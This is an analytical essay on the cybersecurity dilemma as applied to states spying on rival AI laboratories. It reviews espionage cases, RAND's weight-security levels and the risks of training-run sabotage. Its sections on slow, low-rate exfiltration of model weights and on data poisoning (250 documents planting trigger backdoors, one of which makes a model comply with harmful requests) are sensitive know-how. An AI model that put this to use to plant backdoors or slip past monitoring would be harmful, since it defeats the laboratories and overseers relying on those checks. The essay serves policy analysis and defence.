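# The Cybersecurity Dilemma in Monitoring Rival AI Laboratories

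## What is the cybersecurity dilemma?

The cybersecurity dilemma is that when a government breaks into another country's computer networks to protect itself, it threatens that country and may provoke it. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Harvard, applied the security dilemma, an old idea from the study of international politics, to hacking. He argued that two states that mean each other no harm but do not trust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments that fear a rival's progress have a reason to look inside the laboratories and data centers where the rival builds its AI systems.

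An intrusion is any unauthorized entry into a computer network. An intruder who plans to return keeps a foothold, which is hidden access to the network. Most of the difficulty arises because the same foothold can be used for spying or sabotage.

### The security dilemma

The term "security dilemma" comes from the political scientist John Herz. His *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group worries that the others may attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and the competition keeps escalating even if no group is an aggressor. Herz wrote in the first years of the atomic bomb, but he regarded the nuclear standoff as an extreme case of a problem as old as human society. The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very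 similar idea at the same time and, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome the mutual suspicion behind it.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) asked when the danger from the security dilemma is great and when it is small. He defined the dilemma by its effect: much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but states seldom have defences like that. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open. Whatever Britain intended, any navy able to do that could also coerce rivals by raiding their coasts, stopping their trade or cutting off their colonies.

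Jervis thought the strongest driver of the dilemma was the fear of cooperating while the other side does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what a rival is doing, but one that could not has to act on the first ambiguous sign of menace. His example was the American argument over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the weapon first. A government that thinks about advanced AI as those advocates thought about the hydrogen bomb will find it very hard to wait for clearer evidence of what a rival is doing.

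Jervis then identified two variables that determine how much one state's gain in security reduces another's. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. This involves two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether, with the forces each side already has, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. This affects crises, because a state that expects to lose by waiting has reason to strike even if it wanted no war. Beliefs about which side has the advantage also matter, even when they are wrong. Before 1914 most European decision makers thought an attacker could win quickly and easily, so both sides felt pressure to move first, but trenches and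 machine guns turned out to favor the defender.

The other variable is distinguishability, meaning how well an observer can tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. Jervis wrote that an advantage for the defense can only soften the dilemma, whereas a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures "comes close to abolishing it". When the difference is clear, peaceful states can recognize one another, get warning when a neighbor starts to acquire the means of attack, and agree to ban those means.

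Offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis agreed with much of this but still offered some tests. A purely defensive weapon, such as a fortress, can keep the enemy out but cannot enter his territory. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A network intrusion looks offensive by both tests, even when the intruder's motive is wholly defensive, because it enters the other side's territory and usually works only while it stays hidden.

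Jervis combined the two variables into four situations.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors, and crises tend to become wars. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | The dilemma exists but is milder, and states can react slowly and with restraint. Most periods of history resemble this. |
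| **An observer can tell them apart** | There may be no dilemma, but aggression is possible. Preparations for attack give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to acquire offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

The type of nuclear weapon that states rely on can move them from one row to the other. Land-based missiles could destroy cities in retaliation or destroy the enemy's own missiles in a first strike, so neither superpower could infer the other's intentions from them. Missiles on submarines, however, were of little use for destroying other submarines. If both sides relied on them, each could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

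Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete, whatever the balance between offense and defense. If he is right, rivals in AI will compete for security regardless of what an intrusion looks like to its victim. Distinguishability would still affect how a government interprets a particular intrusion when it finds one.

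### Buchanan's argument

Buchanan places states that hack one another in or near the doubly dangerous cell of Jervis's table. He reaches this conclusion in three steps, which he calls pillars, and then argues that the usual remedies fail.

He begins with the needs of an attacker. A government cannot order a precise cyber attack on the day it wants one, because sophisticated malicious software takes time, skilled operators and intimate knowledge of the target's technical details, as Kello (2017) explains in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, a review of the book. The attacker has to break into the target's network to get that knowledge. A state that wants the option of an attack must therefore intrude well before it has decided to use it, as the United States did in Iran under an operation known as Nitro Zeus.

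An intruder can also lose this kind of access. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), which reviews Buchanan's book, Rebecca Slayton points out that an intruder who waits becomes more likely to be found, and that the target may at any time change its systems, deliberately or by accident, in a way that makes the intruder's method useless. She is correcting Buchanan, who in her reading treats a foothold as something an intruder can hold indefinitely. But the risk of losing access may make the dilemma he describes worse. A state that wants a standing option has to keep renewing its access, which gives the victim more chances to discover the intruder, and it has some reason to use the access before it disappears.

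The original part of the argument is that a state with no wish to attack anyone also gains by breaking into foreign networks, because it can learn there what attacks are coming. If it finds the servers from which a rival directs its hacking, it can block traffic to and from them. With a copy of the rival's malicious code, defenders can search their own machines for traces of it. If they learn of a zero-day vulnerability (a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about), they can warn the maker before anyone exploits it.

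Buchanan's main illustration is an American operation against Chinese hackers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, used the code name BYZANTINE HADES for a large set of Chinese intrusions. Leaked American slides, published by Der Spiegel as *Analysis of Chinese methods and performed actions in the context of computer network exploitation* (2015), list at least 30,000 incidents and 500 significant intrusions in Defense Department systems, and more than $100 million spent on assessing the damage and rebuilding networks. The stolen material included a radar design and detailed engine schematics.

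To learn more about one group within this set, BYZANTINE CANDOR, the agency's defenders asked the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, for help. According to Buchanan's reconstruction from a document that Edward Snowden leaked, the unit first broke into the infrastructure that the Chinese operators used as a relay and watched them from there. It then traced them to the computers from which they launched their operations and penetrated five of them. On those machines it found information about future targets, including biographies of defense contractor employees and senior White House officials. It also found the source code of the group's tools, including new ones, and information about the software flaws the group was exploiting.

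All of this intelligence had defensive uses. The NSA can feed it into an automated system that guards American networks. That system can block an intrusion, slow it down, or let the intruder believe it has succeeded when it never reached its target. By 2011 the agency was using the system against 28 major categories of threat. It credited its network defenders with stopping a BYZANTINE HADES attempt against four of the country's most senior military officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These reports of success come from the NSA's own internal papers, and an agency has reasons to describe its programs favorably. The case is still strong evidence of a defensive motive, because defenders requested the intelligence and received the kind that defenders need.

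Buchanan thinks breaking into networks may not be limited to a few very capable states. The United States can collect a great deal passively from the internet's main routers and switches, thanks to its partnerships with telecommunications companies. Countries without that privilege probably depend more on breaking in.

The third pillar concerns the victim. If Chinese security staff had found the Americans on those five computers, they would have seen hidden code controlled by a foreign intelligence service, with very little evidence that its owners only wanted to protect the Pentagon's networks. According to Buchanan, such an intruder could go on to launch an attack, use the foothold to reach other systems, tilt the conditions of a future conflict, or learn how the victim's own intelligence operations work. Jon Lindsay, another of the reviewers in Nye and colleagues, describes this as an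 extension of Jervis's second variable, because the victim has trouble distinguishing intelligence collection from disruption, as well as defense from offense. He adds that the problem is older than computers, since a human agent can spy one day and commit sabotage the next, but that it is particularly acute in networks.

With conventional forces, a country could probably defend itself better by stationing troops inside a potential enemy's borders, where they could see an attack in preparation. No one does this and calls it defense, because it is an invasion. States tolerate some spying, and Buchanan accepts that defensive network intrusions are intelligence work rather than invasions, but he worries that they can quickly turn into something more damaging. Defense One (2017) applied this to American implants (hidden code) aimed at Russia. The implants would look like an offensive operation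 to the Russians, who would respond with defensive measures that would in turn threaten the United States.

The victim also cannot fall back on judging what the intruder is able to do. In the classical security dilemma, as Kello reads Buchanan, states doubted each other's intentions but had fairly reliable information about each other's forces, since a satellite could photograph troop movements. In networks, they lack reliable information about both. They know that rivals have offensive tools, but not how powerful those tools are or where they are aimed. The way to find out is to break into the rival's networks, which starts the cycle again.

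### Why the usual remedies work poorly

Buchanan argues that neither of Jervis's two variables, distinguishability and the balance between offense and defense, offers a way out of the dilemma. Offensive and defensive intrusions are hard to distinguish because they often differ only in the operator's intention. The balance is more contested. Slayton objects that there is no single balance for all of cyberspace. Getting into a network connected to the internet is much easier than getting into an isolated one in a hostile country, and well-managed organizations can defend themselves at lower cost, so analysts have to assess the balance between particular pairs of adversaries. In his roundtable reply, Buchanan accepts these facts but considers them beside the point, because security dilemmas depend on what policymakers believe, and senior officials widely believe that the attacker has the advantage.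 This seems right as an explanation of how the dilemma arises. It also means that better information about defense could weaken the dilemma if leaders accepted it.

The secrecy of the tools also limits other remedies. States might sign arms control agreements, but code gives inspectors almost nothing physical to count. They might reassure a rival by revealing a capability, but it loses most of its value once the rival understands it. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, said that such a capability is "very easy to defend against" once you know much about it. Buchanan also gives little weight to the theory that democracies fight less because they are more open, since a state's misplaced confidence in its own political system can make matters worse. There is also no settled status quo. States have agreed on very little about which intrusions count as normal, whereas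 the superpowers eventually reached some shared understanding of what nuclear weapons and missile defenses signified.

Buchanan proposes several measures that would reduce the danger without removing it. He wants states to raise their baseline defenses, so that ordinary intrusions fail and fewer of them need a response, and to build trust between the most capable pairs of rivals. He also proposes gestures that require a state to give something up, such as supporting stronger encryption or disclosing zero-day vulnerabilities it could have kept for its own use. Davis, in a review also titled *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, reports that Buchanan also advises states to declare in advance how they will deal with significant intrusions. Lindsay doubts that the danger of escalation is as large as Buchanan fears.

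Two criticisms of the book matter when applying it to AI. Slayton finds Buchanan's definition too narrow because it covers only states that intrude to assure their own cybersecurity, while states also intrude for their security in general and for economic and military gain. A government that looked inside a foreign AI laboratory would want to know whether a rival was about to gain a dangerous lead, and would seldom be trying to protect its own networks. The argument therefore has to work in Slayton's broader form, in which the defensive motive is fear of what the rival is building. Kello and Nina Kollars, the third reviewer in the roundtable, complain that Buchanan concentrates almost entirely on states. In AI, the hacked network will often belong to a company, and the government that has to judge the intruder's purpose may hear of the intrusion second-hand.

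### The parts of an AI project

An AI project has several parts that would interest an intruder. The laboratory is the organization that designs the models, and its internal networks hold research code, plans and test results. The data center houses the specialized chips that do the heavy computation, and it may belong to a different company. A training run is the weeks or months those chips spend producing a model from data. During the run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, so that a hardware fault does not erase all their progress. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. A checkpoint contains the weights at the time it was saved, so an intruder who copies one only to measure a rival's progress also takes the unfinished model.

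Applied to AI laboratories, Buchanan's argument yields a testable claim that watching a rival's AI project from inside its networks meets all the conditions of the cybersecurity dilemma. The claim depends on four conditions. First, a state that wants the option of sabotaging a training run must need access well beforehand. Second, a state that wants only to know what its rival is building must learn enough from inside the networks, beyond what it could learn from satellites or published research, to justify the risk of breaking in. Third, the victim must be unable to tell these two intruders apart in time for the difference to matter. Fourth, the ordinary ways of reassuring a rival must work as badly for AI facilities as Buchanan thinks they do for networks in general.

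## Why would a state want to look inside a rival's AI laboratory?

A state would want to look inside a rival's AI laboratory because the facts that matter most to it leave few traces outside. A foreign government can estimate a rival's computing power from a distance, but it has much more trouble finding out what the rival's engineers are doing with that power, how good their newest model is, or whether they have found a better way to train one.

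### What a rival can see from outside

The table sets out the main kinds of outside evidence and their limits.

| Outside evidence | What a rival can learn from it | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Where a data center is, how big it is and roughly when it will open | Which models the owner will train there, and for what purpose |
| Power and cooling | The largest number of chips that could run at once | Whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers |
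| Chip purchases | Roughly how much computation is possible | How much the laboratory gets out of each chip, which depends on its algorithms |
| Hiring | Which specialists the laboratory wants and how fast it is growing | How much of the research AI systems already do |
| Publications | The methods the laboratory has chosen to share | Algorithmic advances it has kept secret |
| Released models | What those models can do, since outsiders can test them | What the laboratory's unreleased models can do |

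Large buildings and power lines are hard to hide, so they are fairly good evidence of a project's size, but they are poor evidence of its purpose because a company can use the same chips to train a model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. Chip counts can also be wrong, since a government that relied on official trade figures would miss smuggled chips. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions a chip-smuggling investigation in which Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee, and charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China.

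A rival can train its own model on a released model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to The Next Web, the White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale. Distillation may give a state that only wants to catch up much of what it needs. It is less useful to a state that wants warning of what is coming, because a laboratory can finish a strong model and keep it for itself. The laboratory may announce the model's test results, but a rival without access to the model cannot check them directly.

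Outsiders also have trouble judging how much AI is speeding up a laboratory's research, because they have to rely on the figures it publishes, while the laboratory can measure the effect from its own records. A rival would badly want to know this, since a laboratory whose AI systems did much of its research could pull ahead without hiring anyone or buying more chips.

The United States met an example of the gap in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 cost considerably less than the leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed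 surprise. The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies "had not gone beyond initial research".

Anyone who judged DeepSeek by its chips would have underrated it. But the case does not prove that American agencies needed to break in. If they had done only initial research, they may have missed things they could have learned from public sources.

### Arnold's observability argument

Arnold wrote his essay in response to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The threat works only if each state can tell when its rival has gone too far. Arnold argues that the United States and China are both likely to fail at this and could do so in two ways.

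A false positive means seeing a threat that is not there. In Arnold's example, the United States notices that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging toward superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States sabotages this harmless project, China may retaliate, and the conflict escalates.

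A false negative means missing a real threat. For example, American agencies might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has started using a powerful new model architecture. The United States would then do nothing, and China would reach superintelligence first, which Arnold thinks would soon make it an unmatched global power.

Arnold thinks a frightened government may decide that retaliation would harm it less than permanent domination by its rival. A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a government believes that an attack would certainly stop the rival's project, and that retaliation would do the same harm whether or not the rival was about to win. Attacking then looks better than waiting once the probability that the rival is about to win exceeds the harm from retaliation divided by the harm from losing. If losing would be twenty times as bad as retaliation,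 the government would attack once it put that probability above 5 percent. The rival can make the same calculation, so it has reason to strike first if it expects an attack. Jervis saw the same pressure in the argument over the hydrogen bomb.

Good information from inside the rival's project could prevent both mistakes. A spy who found the plans for the cloud computing service could reduce that 5 percent to almost nothing, and Washington would no longer have a reason to attack. A government that wants to avoid conflict therefore has a defensive reason to break in, as the NSA had with the Chinese hackers. Some uncertainty would remain, because the rival might plant false documents, and even a laboratory's own engineers do not know exactly what a model can do until they have trained and tested it.

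Arnold first criticizes MAIM for relying too heavily on computing power, chips and data centers as signs of progress. He wants states to also watch talent, energy, new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data. This is sensible, but it would give states more reason to spy. A state can follow talent and energy from outside to some extent, but it can follow secret algorithms only if it has a source inside the laboratory or the laboratory consents to some form of monitoring.

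He also doubts that observers could keep up, because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before its rival clearly understands what has happened. The extreme case is the "fast takeoff" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI system passes human ability within minutes, hours or days. Occasional spying would be useless against a fast takeoff, so a state that took the possibility seriously would want continuous access, despite the greater risk of discovery.

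The number of laboratories makes this worse. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States developing frontier models (the most capable ones), and several more in allied European countries, such as Mistral in France. Many of them spread their work over several sites. A government that wanted to be sure of missing nothing would have to break into many networks, and any one of those intrusions could be discovered and cause a crisis.

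A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to lie about its progress. Arnold suggests that China might release false information to make its AI look weaker than it is, and he considers this rational even though it would destabilize the arrangement. Governments that expect this of each other will trust publications and official statements less and have more reason to look inside each other's laboratories.

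His last objection is that the spying could itself cause the escalation it is meant to prevent. During the Cold War the superpowers tacitly allowed each other some espionage, yet botched missions still nearly led to dangerous escalation. Nobody knows whether the United States and China would tolerate each other's spying on AI. Arnold adds that there is "a fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to get there first. With algorithms the two may be inseparable, because a state whose spies learn how a new training method works can use the method itself.

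The weakest part of the argument is MAIM's premise, which Arnold accepts, that the first country to build superintelligence could gain lasting dominance. If a lead in AI turned out to be modest, or if a rival could catch up within a year, a false negative would be a serious mistake, but the state could recover from it. By the arithmetic above, a government that thought losing was only twice as bad as retaliation would wait until it was more than 50 percent sure. But its leaders would act on their beliefs about the stakes, and they might believe the worst. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, also accept that states need ways to tell a destabilizing project from a data center that only runs consumer services. Arnold doubts that either government would make the distinction accurately and in time.

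### Documented spying on AI targets

There is good public evidence that spies want information about AI. Most of this evidence concerns people and institutions around the laboratories, and the reported evidence of a foreign government's involvement varies a lot between cases.

*Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), a report by the cybersecurity company Proofpoint, describes a China-aligned group that the company calls TA419. In July 2026 the group sent American experts on AI policy phishing messages, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that the hackers posed first as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. In February they had posed as a senior employee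 of the AI company Anthropic and asked a think tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model.

The first emails were harmless invitations, such as one to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Anyone who replied received a link to a fake file-sharing page with a fake login window. The page passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real servers, so the login worked normally, and the hackers could collect the password, the one-time code and the session cookie that keeps a user logged in.

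Proofpoint said the group targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organizations in July, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official, who thought the email seemed slightly off and learned that the sender was an impostor. Neither outlet reports that the group stole anything. Proofpoint attributed the campaign to the group based on its malware, its internet infrastructure and its targets, which match Chinese intelligence priorities. It thought the targets suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone".

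This supports the idea that a rival wants to know what the other side is planning. People who advise on export controls and national AI strategy know something about what a government will do next, but they are unlikely to have access to model weights. They are also probably much easier to hack than a laboratory. However, ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* reports that TA419 has phished think tanks, defense contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025, and that Proofpoint regards this campaign as an extension of the group's usual work.

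Google found a longer and more successful operation. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes a group, called UNC6508, that broke into medical research organizations in the United States and Canada. The earliest known break-in was in September 2023, and the activity continued at one research institution until November 2025. The intruders entered through servers running REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to build surveys and databases. Three months later they installed malware that recorded usernames and passwords and copied itself into each new version of the program. The malware could also run any command on the server and upload files to it.

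More than a year after the break-in, the group used stolen passwords to get into an administrator's account and created an email rule, misspelled "Patroit", that secretly forwarded messages matching its search terms to a Gmail account. The nearly 150 terms, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, are unusually direct evidence of what an intruder wanted. Most concerned defense and technology. AI was one of several subjects, along with military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programs and medical research. Google describes the victims as hospitals, universities, military health institutions and regulators, and does not mention any AI laboratory.

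Whitsell and colleagues have high confidence that UNC6508 carried out the campaign, based on shared infrastructure, the same malware and similar targets. Their published case for a link to the Chinese state is less direct, and is based largely on how well the group's interests match the Chinese government's interests and past espionage. China regularly denies carrying out or condoning illicit hacking.

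Hackers have also targeted the staff of AI companies. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that a Chinese-speaking group had emailed malware to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organization. Proofpoint discovered that attack and, according to ITPro, also uncovered a campaign that year by a China-linked group called UNK_SweetSpecter, whose targets included OpenAI employees.

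In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. A rival would still learn a good deal from such a forum, because researchers there may discuss methods that have not worked yet or that the company will never publish.

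No government attributed the OpenAI intrusion to anyone. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the police, because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. They did not tell the public either, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The news came out in July 2024 through anonymous sources. OpenAI therefore judged on its own, without help from law enforcement, that no state was involved.

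Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential material from the company as an insider, without hacking. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Ding was in talks to join one Chinese technology company and then founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from his company about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

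In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, only that Ding came to want "to make money off the Chinese government". The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

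Although the case is good evidence that one employee can carry valuable AI secrets out of a large company, it is poor evidence of a state watching a rival. The court did not find that a government directed Ding, and what he took would be more useful for building an AI supercomputer than for judging how close Google was to its next breakthrough.

These accounts come from American companies, American prosecutors and journalists outside China, and nearly all the known targets are American, so they don't show how much the United States and its allies spy on Chinese laboratories. Western governments have the same motive, and the NSA has broken into Chinese computers before. Arnold believes that American agencies have followed China's AI progress closely since about 2015, though he cites no particular operation. He thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to spy on than American ones, because leading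 Chinese firms work closely with a state that has few limits on domestic surveillance, while security at American laboratories has been lax. But many Chinese firms release their models openly, so foreign analysts can study them without breaking in.

The public does not know how often states have penetrated frontier laboratories. None of the cases here shows a government inside the systems where such a laboratory trains its models, but this is weak evidence that it has not happened. UNC6508 stayed hidden for more than a year in the networks where Google eventually found it, and Google suspects it had other targets. OpenAI knew about its intruder for more than a year before the public did.

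## What else can be done with access gained for spying?

An intruder who gains access to the systems around a training run to monitor its progress may also be able to copy the model, corrupt it or stop the run. This depends mostly on which systems the intruder can reach and whether they can make changes or only read.

| Act | What the intruder needs beyond reading | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
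| **Reading progress** | Nothing more | Records of logins and opened files, and a little outgoing data |
| **Copying weights** | Access to the stored weights or a checkpoint, and a way to send out a very large file | A large outgoing transfer |
| **Corrupting data or weights** | Permission to change files, and enough knowledge of the project for the change to have an effect | Files that no longer match a trusted copy, or a model that behaves oddly, though a small change may go unnoticed |
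| **Stopping the run** | Control of the machines, of the software that assigns work to them, or of their power and cooling | The run halts, though engineers may at first suspect a fault |

Reading and copying a rival's data only exposes its secrets and leaves the training run intact. MAIM's threat of sabotage depends on being able to corrupt or stop the run, which damages the project itself.

Intruders who break in to spy can often do more than read. UNC6508's password-stealing malware, for example, could also run any command on the server. By contrast, the hacker who read OpenAI's internal forum apparently never gained the access needed to damage a training run.

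Stopping a training run may do less harm than corrupting it. If engineers save a checkpoint every few hours, a sudden halt makes them lose at most a few hours of training, plus the time for repairs, unless the intruder has also destroyed the checkpoints. A corrupted run can continue for weeks before anyone notices, and every checkpoint saved after the change may contain the damage.

### What the volume of data reveals

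Copying a model's weights is conspicuous because the files are so large. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. Sending that file takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second. If each parameter takes two bytes, both times double.

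Progress logs are much smaller than the model. If the laboratory's software records a hundred measurements at each of 100,000 training steps, at ten bytes a measurement, the complete log is 100 megabytes. That is one ten-thousandth of the size of the model, and the slower connection can send it in eight seconds. A victim with good records of outgoing traffic can therefore often tell whether an intruder monitored the training run or took the model.

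This test works less well against a patient thief, who can copy the same terabyte over thirty days at only about three megabits a second. The victim then has to add up traffic over weeks to notice. Large transfers may also be routine in a laboratory that moves checkpoints between sites. The laboratory can improve the test by limiting how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. With a limit of one megabit a second, the theft would take about three months.

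The volume of network traffic is much less useful for detecting tampering with training data or code. An intruder who tampers with them sends information into the network, and the change may be smaller than the logs a spy would take out.

### RAND's baseline for theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American research organization, set a baseline for protecting models. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies, and lists 38 ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They range from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribed employees, compromised suppliers and even a military takeover of the building. Attackers had already used the great majority of them against real organizations.

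RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| **SL2** | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| **SL3** | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an insider with fewer resources but better access |
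| **SL4** | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| **SL5** | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The most capable states can run more than a hundred operations a year of the size in the SL4 row, but only a handful of the size in the SL5 row. A government that feared permanent domination by a rival's AI would presumably use one of those few larger operations against the rival's laboratory.

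Some of RAND's measures would also help a victim work out what an intruder had done. At SL2 the laboratory logs every sensitive interaction with the weights and tracks all copies. At SL3 it regularly compares its systems with a trusted baseline, which can expose unauthorized changes. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored.

However, RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It left out the poisoning of training data, because thieves are less likely to need it, and the wider problem of keeping a model unaltered and available. Many controls against theft would also make sabotage harder, but a high level on RAND's scale does not show that a laboratory could detect a corrupted training run.

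RAND has since extended its method to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 attack vectors for these insights and defines five security levels for protecting them. Six of the vectors are specific to insights, including surveillance of offices and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. A laboratory can concentrate its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. Some are compact enough to give away in a short conversation.

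This makes the volume of data copied a weaker guide to theft than the terabyte example suggests, because a spy who has read how a new training method works has already stolen it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. For a country with the chips, data and engineers to use it, the method could be worth more than the model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a secret method that halved the computation again would be worth roughly eight months of progress.

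A victim also needs good records to use any of these tests, and many laboratories may not have them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarizes a meeting of about fifty experts in July 2025. Participants thought many leading laboratories still had security closer to a university's or a startup's than to that of an organization guarding nationally sensitive technology. They worried about intrusions that go undetected for a long time, and that some companies can see little of what happens inside their own networks. These are opinions from one meeting, and some laboratories may have improved since. But a company that learns of an intruder months later may no longer be able to reconstruct what left its network. Stronger security would help, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels to change how researchers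 work together.

### How little data corruption may need

Poisoning means putting harmful material into a model's training data. One purpose is to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because it behaves normally without the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more data. In this joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250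 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, even though the largest had been trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model processes text, or 0.00016 percent of the training data of the 13-billion-parameter model. As plain text, they take up roughly two megabytes, about a fiftieth of the size of the progress log in the earlier example.

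Two further sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, the team resumed the training of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and their share of the data mattered little. In the other, the team poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model to a particular use. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

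These results are strong evidence about simple backdoors in fairly small models. A one-trillion-parameter model is about 77 times as large as the largest one the team trained, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds at that size. Anthropic cautions in its account of the study that earlier researchers found it harder to plant more complex behaviors, such as writing insecure code. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the team did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the full process of turning a raw model into a safe assistant.

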